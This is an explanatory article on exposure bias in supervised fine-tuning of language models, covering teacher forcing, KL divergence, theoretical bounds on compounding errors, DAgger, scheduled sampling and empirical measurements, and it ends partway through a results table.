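# Exposure bias and whether supervised fine-tuning changes how a language model generates text

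## How a language model learns from examples and how it generates text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on a fixed set of example responses. It is the usual way to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or carries out tasks with software tools. During SFT, the model predicts each piece of a response that a person or another program has already written, given the pieces before it. When the model is in use, it has to continue its own text instead. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and they disagree about how much harm it does. They also disagree more broadly about whether SFT changes what a model does when it writes unaided, or only adds surface habits to tendencies from earlier training.

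### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary cut down to four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end-of-response token. At each step, the model predicts the next token from the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far.

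The program need not sample tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gives. Most systems apply a temperature, a number that sharpens the distribution when it is below 1. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Near zero, the program takes the most likely token every time, which tends to give generic, repetitive text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that sampling with no adjustment has the opposite fault. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that one turns up often enough to spoil sentences. In practice, people use settings between these extremes. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ramos, Alves and Martins, 2026) evaluates its models at a temperature of 0.6, keeps only the 20 most likely tokens, and trims the unlikely tail so that about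 95 per cent of the probability remains. Any description of what a model does therefore depends on its sampling settings as well as the model itself.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prefix before it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore divide a model's behaviour into which prefixes it tends to reach and which tokens it tends to choose after them. These two parts interact because each chosen token becomes part of the next prefix, so a small change early in a long answer can change the rest considerably.

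### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that the previous stage produced. In pre-training, the model gains most of its knowledge by predicting the next token across an enormous body of web pages, code, books and papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) illustrates the current scale. It describes a family of open models, some of which were pre-trained on about 22 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text in an intermediate stage called midtraining. SFT followed, on 250 to 330 billion tokens depending on the model, roughly a hundredth of the pre-training text. Many SFT runs are far smaller, with some tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

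A model that has only been pre-trained makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give a well-known example from early work on GPT, OpenAI's series of models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since exercises often come in lists, but it doesn't answer the request. SFT addresses this problem by training the model on instructions paired with suitable responses.

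Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model writes the responses itself, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely and the others less likely. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers or come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths solution is right.

### The SFT loss and where its prefixes come from

Pre-training and SFT share one objective. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets the two formulas next to each other, and they differ only in the text they draw on and in the role of the prompt, which SFT supplies as context without training the model to predict it. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ (the example response) of $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is

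$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns, and $y_{<t}$ for the demonstration tokens before position $t$. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the average loss over many demonstrations falls.

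The dispute about SFT is about where the tokens in the prefix $y_{<t}$ come from. In training, they always come from the demonstration. Even if the model would have written a different token at position 3, it receives the demonstration's first three tokens before it predicts the fourth. This is called teacher forcing. In free generation, every prefix after the first step contains tokens that the model produced.

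In this example, the prompt is "Where does the Danube end?" and the demonstration consists of the five tokens "In", "the", "Black", "Sea" and a full stop. The table compares the training prefixes with those from one possible run of free generation, in which the model samples "North" at the third step.

| Step | Prefix in training | Token the loss scores | Prefix in free generation | Token drawn |
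|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prompt | In | prompt | In |
| 2 | prompt + In | the | prompt + In | the |
| 3 | prompt + In the | Black | prompt + In the | North |
| 4 | prompt + In the Black | Sea | prompt + In the North | Sea |
| 5 | prompt + In the Black Sea | . | prompt + In the North Sea | . |

The columns agree up to step 3. From step 4, the model is working from a prefix for which this demonstration contributes no term to the loss. It can still draw on pre-training, which covered a great deal of text about the North Sea, and on other demonstrations, which shape the same weights. "Sea" is an excellent token to put after "In the North", but the answer is wrong, and the demonstration contained no example of how to correct such a mistake.

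Suppose the model gives the five demonstration tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9. The loss is then 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.05 + 0.11, or about 1.47. The product of the five probabilities is $e^{-1.47}$, or about 0.23, so at temperature 1 the model reproduces this demonstration in about 23 per cent of free runs. In the other 77 per cent it departs from the demonstration at some point, even though the answer is only five tokens long and the model has learned it fairly well. Many of these departures will be harmless ("It flows into the Black Sea").

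### On-policy, off-policy and off-model data

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, in its current state and with its ordinary prompt. For example, a developer might sample a maths solution from the model, use it for the next update, and then sample a new one. Off-policy data is training text from any other source, such as a solution written by a human tutor. If a different language model wrote the text, it is also off-model, as when a developer trains one company's model on chat answers from another company's model.

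One confusing case falls between these. Suppose a developer tells a model, in its system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's text), to talk like a pirate, collects its answers, and then trains the same model to give those answers without the instruction. The post *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, on the forum LessWrong, reports this experiment and classes the data as off-policy but not off-model, because the model wrote every word but would hardly ever have given these answers under its ordinary prompt. Training on the pirate answers did little or no damage to the models' other abilities, except on a test of instruction following that directly marks down pirate style. Training on another model's ordinary chat answers, by contrast, often lowered maths scores sharply.

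Whether data is on-policy depends on where the text comes from, not on the training objective applied to it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies the usual SFT objective to answers repeatedly resampled from the current model and calls the result on-policy SFT.

A model's own samples can stop matching it during training. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes SFT of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a fixed set of its own samples. The data matched the model perfectly at the start, but training at every practical learning rate (the size of the training steps) lowered the model's score on instruction following. The company suggests that any finite batch of samples differs a little from the model's full distribution, so the first update changes the model, and the stored samples no longer come from the current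 version.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Training moves the model's distribution $q$ towards a target distribution $p$. The standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the direction in which it is measured affects what the model ends up doing. Forward KL, $\sum p \log(p/q)$, is an average over samples from the target, and reverse KL, $\sum q \log(q/p)$, is an average over samples from the model.

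For example, a target distribution might assign a probability of 0.49 to a short correct answer to a question, 0.49 to a long correct answer, and 0.02 to a wrong answer. Two models approximate this distribution.

| Model | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| One-sided | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

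The spread-out model is much closer to the target by forward KL, but the one-sided model is closer by reverse KL. The one-sided model's forward KL comes almost entirely from the long correct answer, which the target gives half the time and the model almost never gives. That answer contributes 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02) = 1.567, and the short answer subtracts 0.330. The spread-out model's reverse KL comes from the wrong answer, which contributes 0.33 × log(0.33/0.02) = 0.925, and the other two answers subtract 0.255. Forward KL is large when the model rarely gives an answer that the target often gives, and reverse KL is large when the model often gives an answer that the target rarely gives. A user who wants correct answers would pick the one-sided model, while a user who wants the target's full variety would not.

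SFT minimizes forward KL. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* for demonstrations written by a teacher model. Forward KL averages $\log p - \log q$ over the teacher's text, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ is that of the model in training. The $\log p$ term does not depend on the model in training, so it can be dropped, which leaves the SFT loss. The same reasoning holds for human authors, with the human distribution as $p$. If the model gave zero probability to any demonstration, its loss would be infinite, which is why *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the forward direction as forcing broad coverage. Reverse KL needs the model's own samples and the target's probability for each of them, and a file of demonstrations contains neither. On-policy distillation, in which a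 teacher model scores the student's own text, provides both.

A model that could match the target exactly would bring both forward and reverse KL to zero, and *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) accordingly presents the trade-off between them as one for a student of limited capacity. The two are also nearly equal close to the target. In the example above, a model at 0.48, 0.49 and 0.03 has a forward KL of about 0.0020 and a reverse KL of about 0.0023. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that models use for long texts, states more generally that near the target the two gradients have the same leading part and differ only in higher-order terms. The choice of direction matters most when the model starts far from the behaviour that the developer wants.

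### Four tests of behavioural change

"SFT changed the model's behaviour" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement in later sections comes from treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another. If a developer fine-tunes a model on demonstrations in which an assistant admits that it does not know the answer to an obscure trivia question, there are four separate things to check.

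1. Lower loss on demonstrations. Given the demonstration prefixes, the model assigns higher probability to the admissions, including ones held back from training.
2. Changed free generation on similar prompts. Asked new trivia questions, the model admits ignorance in its own words more often than before.
3. Changed free generation on unlike prompts. Given a programming task with a missing file, the model reports that the file is missing instead of inventing its contents.
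4. Persistence under further training. The change is still there after the developer trains the model on something else, such as maths problems with RL.

Tests 2 and 3 concern the model's native output distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to whole responses when it generates freely from an ordinary prompt. If a model admits ignorance only when the system prompt includes an instruction to do so, this distribution has not changed.

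A pass on test 1 is weaker evidence about test 2 than one might expect. Lower loss does make the model more likely to generate the demonstration, as the Danube example showed. But suppose a demonstration has 500 tokens and training cuts its average loss per token from 0.5 to 0.4, a respectable gain. The probability of producing that exact response rises from around $10^{-109}$ to around $10^{-87}$. Practically everything the model writes is still some other response, and one has to sample those responses to see what they are like, because the loss on the demonstration does not show it.

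The LessWrong experiments on off-model data show why the unlike-prompt test and the persistence test need separate answers. The training prompts were general chat requests, but several models then did much worse on two sets of competition-style maths problems, and removing the simple maths questions from the training data made no difference. So the training had changed free generation on unlike prompts, for the worse. A little further training on chat answers that the model had written before the fine-tuning usually recovered most of the lost maths performance. This is a severe form of test 4, because the further training was designed to restore the old style.

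Training can also weaken a behaviour unintentionally. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family, only on the company's internal documents, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 85 to 45 per cent. RL had helped to produce the lost behaviour, so this kind of loss is not limited to behaviour learned through SFT. A good result straight after SFT also does not guarantee a good one later. Kang et al. (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that fine-tuning a model only on short examples could raise its maths scores at first, but that it often ended up worse after RL than a model fine-tuned on examples of varied length.

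## Exposure bias and the argument that errors compound

Exposure bias is a mismatch between two distributions of prefixes. Let $d_{\text{demo}}(s)$ be the probability that a prefix $s$ occurs in the demonstrations, and $d_\theta(s)$ the probability that it occurs when the model generates freely. SFT lowers the average loss over $d_{\text{demo}}$, but the text a user reads depends on the model's choices on prefixes from $d_\theta$. The two distributions would be identical if the model's probabilities matched the demonstrators' exactly, and they can differ more as the match gets worse. How much harm the mismatch does depends on how the model behaves on prefixes that the demonstrations never contained.

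Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the problem for recurrent networks, then the standard design for generating text. They argued that an early mistake is fed back into the model as input, and that later mistakes can quickly amplify it because the model may be in a situation that did not occur in training. A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the problem exposure bias. They defined it as the result of training a model only on text from the data and never on its own predictions. They distinguished it from another problem with the same training method, which is that the loss scores one word at a time while people judge the whole text.

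These networks learned to write from the task data alone. Bengio and colleagues' captioning network, for example, learned from the captions of 75,000 images, so it had never seen a prefix that was missing from those captions. Before SFT, a language model has already trained on trillions of tokens, so many prefixes that appear in no demonstration will still be familiar to it. The 2015 argument therefore needs checking again before anyone applies it to SFT.

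### The compounding argument and its bound

Robotics researchers had met the problem earlier, in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples for the program to copy if it drifts towards the edge. Text generation is a special case of imitation learning in which the situation is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the demonstrations.

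The argument that errors compound has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On demonstration prefixes, the model chooses wrongly with some small probability ε at each step.
2. A wrong choice leads to a prefix unlike those in the demonstrations.
3. On such a prefix, the model is more likely to choose wrongly again.
4. The expected number of wrong steps therefore grows faster than the length of the response.

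Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound that grows with the square of the length. The derivation is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Until its first error, the learner is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so its chance of an error at each step averages ε. The chance of any error in $T$ steps is at most the sum of these chances, $\varepsilon T$. After the first error the worst that can happen is that every step is wrong, which costs at most $T$. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

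$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2.$$

If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number of errors would be $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this formula gives 1, while the previous one gives 100.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that no one can improve the quadratic bound in general, because on some tasks the cost does grow quadratically. They also prove a bound that depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If we replace the expert with the learner one step at a time, each replacement adds at most $u$ times the learner's chance of a wrong action at that step, so the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by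 at most $u\varepsilon T$. This bound is linear in $T$ when the expert can recover from any error within a few steps, because $u$ is then a small constant. If some errors cannot be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

In the bound $u\varepsilon T$, ε is the learner's error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, while in $\varepsilon T^2$ it is the learner's error rate in situations that the expert reaches. SFT training measures only the second, as the loss on demonstrations. A developer who wants to use the linear bound also has to measure the model's error rate on prefixes it generated itself, because low training loss does not establish that this rate is low.

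### How much recovery matters

The quadratic bound assumes the most extreme form of the third premise. A simple model shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose a step is wrong with probability 0.01 if the previous step was right, and right with a fixed probability, the chance of recovery, if the previous step was wrong. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps.

| Chance of recovery after a wrong step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
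|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 37 | 901 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 90 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Errors do not affect later steps | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

With no recovery, step $t$ is right only if every step up to and including it was right, so the expected number of wrong steps is the sum of $1 - 0.99^t$ from 1 to $T$, which is 37 for 100 steps. With a 50% chance of recovery at each step, a 100-step response contains about one new error, and each error lasts two steps on average, which gives about 2 wrong steps. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong steps by 70 in the top row. In the rows with recovery, the number soon grows linearly with length. Growth becomes linear for any fixed chance of recovery above zero, with a steeper slope when the chance is lower.

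Ross and colleagues cite a case from a 2006 paper by Kääriäinen that falls between the top two rows. It is mathematically the same as writing alternating 0s and 1s, where one slip makes every later digit wrong until another slip corrects the pattern. Their formula gives about 29 wrong steps out of 100 at the same error rate. After its first slip, the model still follows the rule "write the other digit" 99 per cent of the time, but the slip affects later digits because each digit depends on the one before.

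Whether errors compound therefore depends on the task as well as the model. A mistyped word in an essay changes little. A wrong intermediate result in a calculation makes the results that follow from it wrong too, unless the model checks its work, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot undo the mistake.

### The claim that long answers are doomed

A popular version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. In a post reproduced on the Japanese-language page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defines $e$ as the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers", and concludes that an answer of length $n$ is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially as $n$ grows. He argues that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot remove the problem, and that the remedy is to stop building models that generate each token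 from the ones before it. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the conclusion in September 2025.

The recovery model, with ε in place of $e$, is a useful test of this formula. In every row of the table, the chance of 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent, because the rows differ only in what happens after an error. But if the response ends in a final answer, that answer is correct whenever the last step is right. The chance of that is 37 per cent with no recovery, 91 per cent with a 1 in 10 chance of recovery, and 98 per cent with an even chance. At 1,000 steps, it falls to 0.004 per cent with no recovery and stays the same in the other two cases. So $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ is the chance of a response with no errors, and it equals the chance of a correct answer only if errors are permanent.

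Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats the assumptions, that errors are independent and unrecoverable, as an empirical question. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether generation might instead correct itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model that reasons in writing can give a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

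LeCun's definition can be read as counting only fatal errors towards $e$, since a response that can still end well has not left the tree of correct answers. On that reading, the argument doesn't need errors to be independent. Let $e_t$ be the chance of a fatal error at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of a correct answer is then exactly the product of the terms $1 - e_t$, and it falls exponentially as long as every $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level. Nothing in the argument shows that it does. If only 5 tokens in a 100-token answer can be fatal errors, and each is fatal 1 per cent of the time, the answer is correct about 95 per cent of the time. One also cannot estimate $e$ by counting ordinary slips per token, because most slips may not be fatal.

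### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the training examples that the expert's recordings lack. For the driving program, it works like this:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the situations it gets into, including those at the edge of the road.
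3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert labels the situations but doesn't choose them. In an optional version, the expert also acts in place of the policy part of the time in the early rounds, when the policy is so bad that it gets into situations a better one would never see. Ross and colleagues found that leaving this out often worked best. They tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and a handwriting recognition benchmark, and it did better than earlier methods on both games. They also proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the policies has an error rate, in the situations it gets into itself, close to the best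 that any single policy could achieve on the collected data. The linear bound $u\varepsilon T$, plus a constant, then applies to that policy.

Step 3 is the hard step for text because it requires an expert who can name the right next token after any prefix the model produces, however strange. Ranzato and colleagues judged computing that token to be generally intractable. Much of the later work on training with a model's own outputs amounts to finding a substitute for this expert. On-policy distillation, for example, uses a teacher model.

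### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

Scheduled sampling, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, was the first remedy aimed at neural text generators, and it needed no expert. At each position during training, the model receives the demonstration's previous token with probability $p$, and otherwise receives a token it generated itself. The probability $p$ starts at 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and falls as training goes on, so the model works increasingly from its own text. The target at each position remains the demonstration's token.

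In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised the score on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and it helped Bengio and colleagues win a 2015 captioning competition. Their other results make it less clear that exposure bias was the reason. When they replaced tokens with words drawn at random from the vocabulary instead of the model's own words, BLEU-4 still rose to 29.2. CIDEr, another overlap measure, rose from 89.5 to 90.9 with random words and to 92.1 with the model's own, so random words gave more than half of the gain. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training with noise of any kind. The method also helped with parsing sentences into grammatical trees, but they say they cannot tell whether it reduced the mismatch or just limited overfitting to a small training set. When they trained the captioning model entirely on its own tokens, which removes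 the mismatch in prefixes, BLEU-4 fell to 11.2.

The unchanged targets help to explain why. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the demonstration "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the demonstration, so training pushes the model to write "walk" again. Under DAgger, the expert would instead have chosen what should follow "I took a walk".

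Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the objective itself is flawed. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the true distribution does not minimize the loss. The proof uses sequences of two symbols, which place names can illustrate. Suppose the data contain "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often. When training keeps the demonstration's first word, "York" always follows "New". When training replaces that word with one the model generated, the replacement is independent of the demonstration, so the target after "New" is equally likely to be "York" or "Angeles". If the probability $p$ of keeping the demonstration's word is 0.5, the model with the lowest loss gives "York" a probability of only 0.75 after "New", and a quarter of its place names are "New Angeles" or "Los York". As $p$ approaches 0, that share rises to half, and the second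 word no longer depends on the first.

Huszár argues that in longer sequences the method pushes a model towards learning which words are common at each position, without using what it has already written. This makes the model robust to its own mistakes, but only because they no longer affect its predictions. Huszár suspects that the good captioning results came partly from stopping training before the model reached this optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed a rival method, accepts the objection.

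Huszár also doubted the diagnosis behind scheduled sampling. Ordinary training minimizes forward KL divergence, so a model with too little capacity to fit the data exactly will spread its probability too widely and sometimes write nonsense. On this account, changing the prefixes does not address the cause. Reverse KL would discourage the nonsense, but Huszár considered it impractical to optimize directly from a fixed set of samples.

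### When imitation avoids the length penalty

The quadratic bound stood for over a decade as the standard theoretical reason to distrust plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for training with log loss, the loss that SFT uses. Their result for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation is

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

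where the shortfall is how much less reward the learner earns than the expert, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward for a response, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Length does not appear. With 1,000 demonstrations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a logarithm of 10, the shortfall is at most 0.08 whether the responses have 100 tokens or 10,000.

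This is consistent with the earlier derivation, which added up the chances of an error at each step and so allowed for errors spread over as many different responses as possible. Log loss summed over a demonstration is the negative log probability of the whole demonstration, so minimizing it fits the distribution of whole responses. Foster and colleagues use this to limit the chance that a response contains any error. They note that this chance is the same whether the expert or the learner is generating, because the two responses are identical up to the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's situations to the learner's therefore does not add the extra factor of $T$, as it had seemed to.

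The result rests on several assumptions:

- The set of candidate models contains one that behaves exactly like the expert.
- The set does not become more complex as responses get longer. This is plausible for a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it uses the same weights at every position.
- The total reward for a response stays within a fixed range. If every token can earn or lose a point, $R$ grows with length, and so does the bound, though only linearly.
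- Training finds the model with the lowest loss, or comes close.

People who write demonstrations vary their wording, so SFT is closer to the case where the expert does not always make the same choice. In that case, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. It is still independent of length if the total reward is bounded, but with a reward at every token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on these rates in every case.

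They also tested the theory, giving the learner the same architecture as the expert so that a perfect copy was possible. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall hardly changed or even fell as episodes went from 50 steps to 500. In the one language task, where a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. They suggest that longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert, which breaks the second assumption. As evidence, they show that the expert's weights, an indirect measure of its complexity, grow with sequence length. Longer answers are often harder in real use as well, so a user could see quality fall with length even if exposure bias played no part.

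Interaction can still help. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Learning from recordings takes a great many demonstrations because the learner has to master the first action. With DAgger, the learner can skip the first action and learn only the correction, which takes only a handful of episodes. Two steps leave hardly any room for errors to compound, so this is a separate reason to train a model on its own outputs.

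Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) still apply the older argument to SFT in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. They argue that a model trained with teacher forcing never learns to recover from its errors, and that in use these errors lead it into contexts its training did not cover. They cite Foster and colleagues for the claim that errors grow faster than sequence length, although that paper's main finding is that log loss can avoid such growth. Their premise that the model never learns to recover is also too strong. It fits training on demonstrations that contain no corrections, but pre-training text contains many.

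### The next-token prediction barrier

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that some candidate model matches the expert exactly. A small model that learns from a much larger one may lack the capacity, and a human demonstrator may know things that are not in the prompt. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compare the model that training selects with the best available model by measuring how far each one's distribution over whole responses is from the expert's, using squared Hellinger distance. The ratio of the two distances is the approximation factor. If the selected model is at distance 0.05 and the best available model is at 0.001, the factor is 50. They show that for ordinary log loss, this factor can grow in proportion to the length of the response.

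A numerical version of one of their constructions shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts, responses of 100 tokens, and two candidate models. Model A is perfect on 999 prompts and fails on the last one, where it gives each demonstration token a probability of only 0.1. Model B is perfect on that prompt and 769 others, but on the remaining 230 it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

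| | Total loss | Wrong responses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 × 2.30 = 230 | 1 |
| Model B | 230 × 0.22 = 51 | 46 |

Training selects model B because its loss is lower, even though it gives users 46 times as many wrong responses as model A. The loss counts model A's single failure once for every token, although the response was already wrong at the first token. At 200 tokens, the same construction gives model B 92 wrong responses. Quality gets worse with length here because of how log loss ranks imperfect models, not because the models drift into unfamiliar prefixes. Huszár had suggested something close to this ten years earlier.

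Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better objective would help. They prove that for any method that adds up losses token by token, the approximation factor grows at least in proportion to length in the worst case. This limit is the next-token prediction barrier. The demonstrations contain enough information to get past it, because a method that compares candidate models on the probabilities of whole responses keeps the factor constant. But that method has to compare every pair of candidates, which is impractical for large models. For a simplified class of language models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better than the barrier if a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as people believe.

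The barrier is a worst-case result, and its proof uses an unusual case. Unlike a transformer, the models in that case share no weights between positions, and the best of them is extremely close to the expert, at a distance that halves with every extra token. The result does not predict how much a particular fine-tuned model will lose on long responses. The proof applies not only to SFT but also to some interactive methods in which an expert labels situations the learner itself encounters. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the barrier.

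## Measurements of error accumulation in language models

The bounds on compounding errors allow anything from linear to quadratic growth, so only measurement can show how fast errors grow in a particular model. The usual experiment gives the same model different prefixes. If exposure bias matters, the model should do worse after a prefix it wrote itself than after one written by a human, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

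However, a widening gap can have several causes. The model's own prefixes may be unlike anything in its training data. They may also contain errors, and a model that predicts text well would predict more errors after them, because a writer who has made some errors is likely to make more. Long prefixes may also be harder for the model to use, whoever wrote them.

### Human prefixes compared with the model's own

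He, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), using a 16-layer transformer and a recurrent network. Both models were trained only on Wikipedia articles and were very small by present standards. The researchers published a revised version as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021).

Each model received the first 20 words of an article, then a prefix of 20 to 60 more words, either from the real article or from the model itself, and wrote another 20 words. Exposure bias was measured by dividing the score of the text written after human prefixes by the score of the text written after the model's own, so a ratio of 1 means no exposure bias. For the transformer, the ratio on BLEU stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Only one ratio, on a measure of diversity, rose with prefix length, from 1.002 to 1.008. Human raters, scoring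 quality out of 5, gave 3.61 to text written after 60-word human prefixes and 3.59 to text written after the model's own. The gap in consistency with the prefix was larger, at about 3 per cent, but did not grow with prefix length either.

BLEU doesn't measure whether a continuation fits the text before it, so the researchers also compared the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. The true probabilities for human text are unknown, so they used text generated by the 16-layer model instead and trained a 4-layer model on it. The small model's probabilities were 0.1 to 2.7 per cent further from the large model's after its own prefixes than after the large model's prefixes, and this difference again did not grow.

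Shuffling the words of a human prefix lowered the transformer's BLEU score by 6 to 10 per cent and increased the small model's distance from the large one by nearly 90 per cent. But when He and colleagues let the model keep writing after a shuffled prefix and scored only the later text, the drop in quality shrank as the model wrote more. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it keeps errors from building up.

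They also give a reason to expect a small gap. Exposure bias can be large only if a model does worst on the prefixes it generates most often. They constructed a two-letter example with a ratio of 1.8, in which the model nearly always starts with the letter it continues badly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model's most frequent prefixes tend to be common in the training data, so it has been trained on them the most.

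A ratio near 1 does not indicate whether a model's text is good. He and colleagues point out that a model that draws every word independently of the words before it would pass their test, because no prefix can affect it.

### Accumulated error relative to a reference model

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached a less reassuring result with GPT-2, a model from 2019, in its version with 117 million weights. Their reference for good text was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Let $D(s)$ be the forward KL divergence between the reference's next-token probabilities and the model's after a prefix $s$. They add this up over the first $l$ tokens in two ways:

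$$\varepsilon_{\le l} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_{\text{ref}}}[D(s_t)], \qquad R_{\le l} = \sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_\theta}[D(s_t)].$$

The first is the average error per token on reference prefixes, which the Wikipedia articles supply, and the second is the total error on the model's own prefixes. The two metrics are then

$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R_{\le l}}{\varepsilon_{\le l}}, \qquad \%\text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R_{\le l} - l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}} \times 100.$$

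Suppose a model's average error on reference prefixes is 0.2 per token. If its errors did not accumulate, its total error over 500 tokens would be 100. If the total on its own prefixes is 139, the accumulated error is 139/0.2 = 695 instead of 500, an excess of 39 per cent.

Arora and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and let it continue to a length of up to 512 tokens. Accumulated error grew faster than length, and the percentage by which it exceeded proportional growth rose almost linearly. This excess depended heavily on the method used to choose each generated token.

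| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time | 61% | 90% |
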